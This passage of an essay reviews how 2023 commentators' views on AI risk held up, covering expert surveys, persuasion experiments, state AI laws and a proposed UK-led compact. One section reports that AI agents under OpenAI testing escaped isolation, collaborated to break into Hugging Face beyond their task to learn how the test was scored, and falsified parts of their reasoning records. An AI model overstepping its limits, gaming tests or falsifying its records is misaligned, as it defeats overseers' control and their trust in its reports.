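The suspicion of marketing is reasonable. The science magazine Undark wrote that "Doomsaying is great marketing", because a product that could end human existence must be powerful, and customers will not want to be left without it. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, makes a subtler comparison with tobacco. In 1953 cigarette executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to respond to evidence against smoking by asking for more research, and so used doubt to delay action. He argues that AI companies delay action by flooding the debate with possible future risks. This argument does not require anyone to be lying, since even a sincere fear can be convenient for a company if it draws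 attention away from harms that a regulator could act on now.

But marketing explains too little of why people say these things. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before any of his equity would have vested, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) adds the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was discussing the danger of superintelligence in 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry. Fear is also not a very good sales pitch. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observes that when companies tell Americans how powerful AI will become, the obvious reply is "Then why are you racing to build it?"

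Alexander also argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside. He overstates this a little when he says neither Geoffrey Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, because he has just described Hinton leaving Google. But Hinton did leave, and his warnings did not help Google sell anything. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with them and runs a $3 billion AI company, says he isn't worried, though he would have a good reason to predict doom if it were mainly a sales technique.

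Alexander's evidence shows that the fear is sincere, but not that it is correct. Some of it supports the view that the fear comes from a closed culture. Amodei was persuaded in 2013, before large language models existed, so their behaviour cannot have been what persuaded him. Farrell, a political scientist, makes this point about the field in general. He thinks a "monocultural community" has largely captured the debate, and that its members formed their hopes and fears from philosophy and science fiction long before anyone built the models. He does not think they are stupid, or that most of them are hypocrites, but people who share a story will tend to fit each new model into it.

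In 2023 Klein, who knew this community well and liked it, told 80,000 Hours that he found it "a little bit weird" how many people who feared AI were building it and how few had moved to Washington to regulate it. He thought they stayed in San Francisco because AI is exciting to work on, they enjoy one another's company, and moving to Washington would take them away from the centre of things.

The cultural explanation accounts less fully for David Robinson, who led the team that wrote OpenAI's safety documentation and resigned in the autumn of 2026. Josh Marshall, in Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*, describes him as an outsider to Silicon Valley who joined in 2023 sceptical of both the utopians and the prophets of doom. Three years later, Robinson could no longer be sure that the arguments about catastrophe were wrong. Marshall, himself a sceptic, found this informative but suspected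 that nobody can work somewhere for three years without absorbing its assumptions. That objection is hard to answer because it applies to anyone who has seen the systems from the inside. Farrell notes that the labs have a near monopoly on data about what the most advanced AI can do. This makes it hard for outsiders to do without the builders' testimony or to check it.

There are no past superintelligences from which to calculate a chance of extinction, so Hubinger's figure of 10 percent is a judgement, and his colleagues may have influenced it. His statement that Anthropic has no plan for controlling a superintelligence is good evidence, because he was admitting a failure at his own workplace and in his own specialty. It supports the claim that the builders do not know how to control what they hope to build next, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the result would be extinction.

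### The agents that broke into Hugging Face

Evidence about control can also come from actual incidents. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. Some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. OpenAI gave access to three outside investigators, two from the evaluation group METR and one from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found.

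OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 joined the attack. Much of the trouble began with agents whose tasks were impossible because of a flaw in the test. They looked for ways to cheat, pooled what they learned and divided up the work. They seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored, not to steal the answers. Agents joined in even though they recognised in their written reasoning that the attack lay outside their assigned task. According to a comment on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, one agent refused after reasoning that the plan was malicious.

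Wallace-Wells could say in 2023 that people had steered the chatbots into misbehaving. OpenAI did give these agents hacking problems, but nobody told them to target Hugging Face. The builders lost control of a system they had confined, and the agents had not simply misunderstood their instructions.

The incident is weaker evidence for the fears in Hubinger's post. The agents were trying to pass a test, and the attack wound down after many of their runs ended. Ordinary engineering problems were part of the cause, as tasks were broken and a shared service did not keep its users apart. A stronger system with a larger goal might behave the same way and be much harder to stop, but that is an extrapolation.

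The investigation also complicates Klein's remark about computational static. Modern agents write out their reasoning in words, and the investigators could read about 1,300 transcripts of it. Klein had no comparable evidence in 2023. But the written reasoning does not fully describe the underlying computation, and the agents had been researching how to falsify their own records. About 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained falsified passages, all small. The three investigators also had far too much text to read themselves, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they described as often unreliable.

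The investigators did not control the terms of their work either. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises. The company chose the dates they could examine, which left out a later breach of its infrastructure, and it could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. They wrote that, except where they said otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. The LessWrong commenter wanted editorial independence and access like that of the US agency that investigates air crashes.

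Klein predicted in 2023 that Congress would act only after something went wrong, probably a banal failure such as an infrastructure breakdown or a huge scam. He was partly right. By September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence, and Thompson (2026), in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment*, reports that dozens of politicians in America and elsewhere were calling for new safety rules. But in Thompson's account, Coxon's resignation prompted them, rather than the break-in, which had been public for weeks.

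### The columnists' later views

The race that Klein described has not stopped. Coxon, who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, said the companies were more focused on beating each other than on acting responsibly, according to PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). But the idea of slowing down no longer seems childish. Foster (2026), in *AI leaders call for a slowdown*, reports that Amodei himself published an essay arguing that AI was advancing at an unsafe pace.

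Klein's own use of AI changed more than his opinion of it. In a later column, which the German commentary *Ezra Klein und sein KI-Moment* quotes, he admitted that for years he had found no place for AI in his daily routine. It had been like "an intern who demanded oversight when what I needed was insight". Then better models made it, within about six months, as much a part of his day as search engines had once been. His argument had always been about where the technology was heading, and when he wrote that AI would change everything, it had not yet changed how he worked.

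Klein continued to take the worst outcomes seriously enough to interview Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone. Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, responded with *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* Newport's position resembles the one Wallace-Wells took in 2023. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Newport dismisses extinction but finds the nearer harms worrying and entirely avoidable. He adds that slowing down OpenAI and Anthropic would not stall AI overall, since many of the most impressive systems, such as those that study proteins or drive cars, have little to do with language models.

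Douthat has become more wary of the magicians. When he interviewed Amodei in February 2026, his main question was whether "the lords of artificial intelligence" were on the side of the human race, according to *Claude's constitution and other matters AI* (2026), which is close to what Livingston had wanted him to ask. In May he returned to the nonhuman mind. *Douthat, A.I., and Pope Leo* (2026) quotes a column in which he imagines two futures. In one, AI persuades people that their own minds are only computers, which would be a victory for atheism. In the other, the contrast with machines makes consciousness seem more mysterious, and mystical experience gains appeal because computers cannot have it. Having written in 2023 about people who hoped to find another consciousness, he was now asking how that search would affect their belief in their own.

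In his column of 31 May 2026, "We Have to Take the Future of A.I. Into Our Own Hands", Klein complains that the public debate has been almost entirely about preventing harm. As *A Public Agenda for AI [Ezra Klein]* (2026) summarises it, he wants governments to decide what AI should do for the public and to pay for it. Klein had previously called for an enforceable slowdown, but he had also said much the same to 80,000 Hours in 2023. He complained then that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, was getting less attention than chatbots because chatbots had a clearer path to profit.

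## Harari, Harris, Raskin and Friedman: society cannot adapt in time

Klein wanted governments to decide what AI should do for the public. Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin doubted that governments could do so in time, because AI might first disrupt the politics through which people make such decisions. In their guest essay of 24 March 2023, they asked world leaders to "buy time". Thomas Friedman, writing three days earlier, was more excited by the technology, but he too thought the old ways of governing would not be enough.

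### Language as the operating system

Harari, Harris and Raskin thought that culture relies on language as a computer's programs rely on its operating system. Banknotes, laws, gods and nations have force only because people have told one another what they mean. In a passage that the South African site Stuff quotes, they wrote that by mastering language, AI was seizing "the master key to civilization, from bank vaults to holy sepulchers". It needs neither a robot body nor understanding in Chomsky's sense to do this.

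They then extended this argument to democracy, which they called a conversation. Conversation relies on language, they argued, so it breaks down once someone or something "hacks" the language. They also expected AI to digest the whole of human culture and produce new stories, images, laws and policies, until people lived largely among the products of a non-human intelligence.

Harari, Harris and Raskin thought humanity had already lost one encounter with AI. This "first contact" was with the AI that chooses what people see on social media. Companies designed it to hold users' attention, and it also drove them apart politically. The second contact was with GPT-4 and similar tools. The three writers wanted leaders to upgrade "19th-century institutions" before politics and daily life came to depend on AI, because afterwards it would be too late. As Mollman points out, they proposed no specific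 law. Harari proposed one a month later in The Economist. He argued that companies should have to show that new AI tools are safe before releasing them, as drug companies do, and called for an equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration.

Some of their arguments are weaker than they sound. Their evidence for the first defeat was that Americans could no longer agree on who won elections, but the losing candidate in 2020 told his supporters that he had won, and they could hear that without an algorithm. They also noted that no human can hope to beat a computer at chess, and asked what would happen when the same was true of art, politics or religion. A program can learn chess by playing itself millions of times because the game has fixed rules and a clear winner, which religion lacks. Researchers can test the remaining claim, that machines that write well can change a great many minds.

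### Can chatbots change people's minds?

In an Econlib reply to Harari's Economist essay, the economist Pierre Lemieux took the danger more seriously than one might expect from a libertarian. He described history as two races, one to discover the secrets of the universe and one to educate people well enough to resist swindlers and tyrants. He thought the future would be bleak if machines came close to human intelligence before the public became hard to fool. But he thought Harari's remedy would make things worse, because a state that controls AI may end up "unleashing the robots against disobedient individuals". He preferred to leave AI free, with many people and institutions sharing it.

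Lemieux's fear of the state is reasonable, but Harari had asked for AI to be tested before release, not for the government to run chatbots. The state can regulate AI without owning it, as it does with drugs. Sharing AI widely also gives swindlers access to it.

One of Lemieux's readers raised a harder objection, that propaganda has never been in short supply because millions of people already write it for free. "Attention is scarce, not text," he wrote, and asked how a bot would ever get his attention. Another reader answered by describing a text-message scam he had been playing along with. The swindlers chat with each victim for weeks to build trust before they ask for money, which takes a lot of human labour. A chatbot could do this with everyone at once, remember everything each person had said, and adapt its pitch to them. Harari similarly worried that AI could form intimate relationships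 with people and use those relationships to change their opinions.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested how well 19 language models persuade people on 707 political issues, in three experiments with 76,977 participants. Extra training for persuasion made the models up to 51 percent more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made them up to 27 percent more persuasive. These gains are relative, so a model that had moved opinion by 6 points on a 100-point scale would move it by about 9 after a 51 percent gain. Tailoring the message to the individual and using a larger model mattered less. The models persuaded mainly by supplying a lot of information, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made them less accurate.

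Harari, Harris and Raskin were right that chatbots can shift political opinions, and right to worry about truth. Harari's idea that a machine wins people over by knowing them intimately has less support. The experiments also leave the first reader's question open, because the participants had agreed to take part and most voters can simply end the chat.

### The survey behind the aeroplane

In their essay, Harari, Harris and Raskin wrote that half of the researchers in a 2022 survey saw at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, from future AI systems. They asked readers whether they would still board an aeroplane if half the engineers who built it gave it a 10 percent chance of crashing and killing everyone on it.

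The figures come from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, contacted about 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine-learning conferences, and 738 of them, or 17 percent, replied. They were researchers from across the field rather than the builders of ChatGPT in particular, and the survey closed nearly four months before ChatGPT came out. Their combined forecasts gave a 50 percent chance that by 2059 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

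The essay referred to about 700 researchers, but the 10 percent median came from only 162 of them, who estimated the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause extinction or similar disempowerment. Another 149 people answered a broader question about the probability that "future AI advances" would cause the same outcome. Their median was 5 percent.

No single person could coherently give both answers. Call the narrower event *A* and the broader one *B*. Every future in which people lose control of AI and die out as a result is also a future in which AI causes extinction, so *A* cannot happen without *B*, and

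P(*A*) ≤ P(*B*).

Katja Grace, who led the survey, called the result "weirdly more" in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) and suggested that it might be an accident of who received which question. AI Impacts had assigned the questions at random to different people, so one group's median need not match another's. On a third question, about whether the long-run effect of such machines would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", 48 percent gave a chance of at least 10 percent. If the same share of researchers would give at least 10 percent for loss of control, they would still make up half or more of a random group of 162 about three times in ten, and the median would then jump from 5 percent to 10. AI Impacts also suggests that a more specific story can feel more likely because it is easier to picture.

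That 48 percent makes the essay's "half" less misleading than it first appears, although a quarter of the respondents to the same question put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at zero. Passengers would also refuse to board a plane with a 5 percent chance of crashing. A bigger problem with the aeroplane comparison than the choice of median is that engineers can study earlier flights and crashes. The AI experts are plainly not working from the same evidence as one another, since about half put the risk at one in ten or more and a quarter see none.

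### What the critics got wrong, and what they got right

Mathias Sundin claimed that the survey's response rate was only 4 percent. Dividing 162 answers by 4,271 invitations gives about that figure, but most of the 738 respondents never saw the question. Grace (2025) explains in *FAQ* that her team sends most questions to a random 5 to 50 percent of respondents so that it can ask more questions. In the 2023 survey, an average of 96 percent of those who saw an ordinary question answered it. Asking a smaller random group makes the results less precise but does not bias them.

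The 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), was much larger, with 2,778 researchers from six publication venues instead of two. Depending on the question's wording, between 38 and 51 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The median answer to the general extinction question was again 5 percent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the mean of the 1,321 answers as 16.2 percent, which is higher than the median because a minority gave very high numbers. Still, 68 percent of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

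Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collected researchers' objections to the survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, read the questions and declined to take part. Some questions required respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform people at every task, which not every researcher accepts, and he doubted that most respondents were analyzing the risks carefully. Tim van Erven took part but regretted it because the survey did not specify how AI would cause extinction. Other critics pointed to AI Impacts' funding from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that treats AI as a leading threat to humanity. Margaret Mitchell of Hugging Face objected that the survey left out the main conferences on AI and ethics.

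Grace has a good answer to the suspicion that worried people were more likely to answer her survey. Her invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and researchers who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had the same median answer, 5 percent. Self-selection can distort results far more. At a public event on AI and existential risk at Harvard, the audience's median answer beforehand was between 40 and 60 percent.

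But Dietterich's doubt about careful analysis still holds. Grace writes that experts' predictions are inconsistent and unreliable, and that it isn't clear how much of the 5 percent refers to literal extinction. She also reports an experiment by other researchers in which people saw examples of rare events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, before answering in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of the chance of extinction were nearly a million times lower. Grace doubts that this undermines her survey, because someone who meant one in a million would type 0 or 1, not 5. She is probably right, but an estimate that can change so much with how the question is asked is a poor basis for deciding whether to board the plane. It better supports her more modest conclusion that nobody can honestly say AI researchers are unworried.

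In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) analysed 4,260 survey responses from the summer of 2024. Asked what one thing worried them most, only 3 percent of respondents named existential risk, while 11 percent named malicious use, the most common answer, and 9 percent named misinformation. These results are compatible with those of surveys like Grace's, though O'Donovan and colleagues present them as a corrective, because a man who thinks he has a 5 percent chance of a fatal heart attack may still worry most about his job. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6 percent, which counts everyone who started the questionnaire. Grace puts it at 4 percent, which fits the share of invitations that led to an analysed response.

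Together, the surveys support the essay's main argument more than they support its aeroplane analogy. More than half of the researchers in the 2023 survey thought AI's effect on misinformation deserved substantial or extreme concern. When O'Donovan and colleagues gave researchers a list of possible harms, disinformation was among the top three, as it was for the British public.

In October 2025 Grace described the results of a 2024 round as "coming soon". A year later, Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on a different survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This survey measured what researchers want, which they know better than the probability of extinction.

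### Friedman and his tutor

In "Our New Promethean Moment", Friedman presented AI as a tool as far-reaching as the printing press, and as both useful and dangerous, like the fire that Prometheus stole from the gods and gave to humans in Greek myth. He wanted broad coalitions to govern AI because a change that affects everything is too big for any one company or ministry.

Jacobin's *ChatGPT Will Never Replace Thomas Friedman* mocked the column as "a sprawling free jazz riff" about AI and The Wizard of Oz. The joke is mostly about Friedman's prose, but the article also makes a serious complaint that he had announced, as he often did, that vaguely defined things were happening faster and faster and that the old formulas would no longer work. The printing press is a good comparison for the size of the change, but a less comfortable one for the remedy, because the coalitions of rulers and clergy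 who tried to govern printing relied largely on licences and censorship, the measures Lemieux feared.

Friedman's column opened with a conversation with Craig Mundie, a former head of research and strategy at Microsoft whom he calls his technology tutor. Friedman was still relying on Mundie in 2026, when he wrote about Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model skilled at finding security holes in software. According to flyingpenguin's *Existential AI Threat Friedman Warns About is Craig Mundie*, a hostile blog post, the 2026 column quoted Mundie at length, adopted his three-step plan and cited no other technical source. The post also lists failed Microsoft products that Mundie backed, including Windows CE and WebTV, but those failures do not show that he is wrong about hacking. It is fairer to criticize Friedman for depending on one adviser, because a columnist who cannot check what his adviser tells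 him cannot know when the adviser is wrong.

Friedman used the Mythos column to call for the United States and China to cooperate on AI, as he had in 2025. flyingpenguin thought this absurd in a week when Washington was restricting chip sales to China. But the United States and the Soviet Union negotiated limits on nuclear weapons while each was trying to stay ahead, and it is rivals who need such agreements. flyingpenguin also mocked Friedman's scenario of children accidentally shutting down a power grid as a panic left over from the 1980s. That dismissal looks too relaxed after the break-in at Hugging Face. Friedman's proposal doesn't give either government a reason to go first, the same difficulty that Klein had with the race.

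### How much time, and which rules

Harari, Harris and Raskin called buying time the first step. More than three years later, in *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of leading AI companies wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" if AI begins to automate AI research. They did not ask for a pause, but they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for slowing down, because those tools do not yet exist.

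Competition still makes it hard to slow AI development. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations in September, Martin thought the companies' competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. President Trump opposes one because he fears China would gain an advantage. But in a poll reported by Ortutay and Sanders (2026) in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 64 percent of American adults chose "too fast" and 8 percent "too slow". About eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control.

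Several American states have meanwhile passed rules for the largest AI developers. The details below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), except those on the Illinois audits, which come from *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

| Law | In force | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report incidents within 15 days |
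| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 |

These duties give officials and the public more information, and the Illinois audits come closest to the outside checks the signatories of the pause letter wanted. But the duties fall well short of the standard for medicines that Harari used as a comparison, under which a company must show that a product is safe before selling it. The penalties are also small. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, or 0.2 percent of that threshold. The duties also do little about the harm the essay put first, the effect of machine-written language on culture and democratic debate.

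Friedman's broad coalition has so far only been proposed. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The G20 includes the United States and China, the two governments Friedman wanted to see cooperating, so the compact would at least bring them into the same talks. Britain does not yet have a dedicated AI law of its own. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026), Burnham indicated that the international principles should come first, although a parliamentary committee had asked in September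 for a dedicated AI bill.
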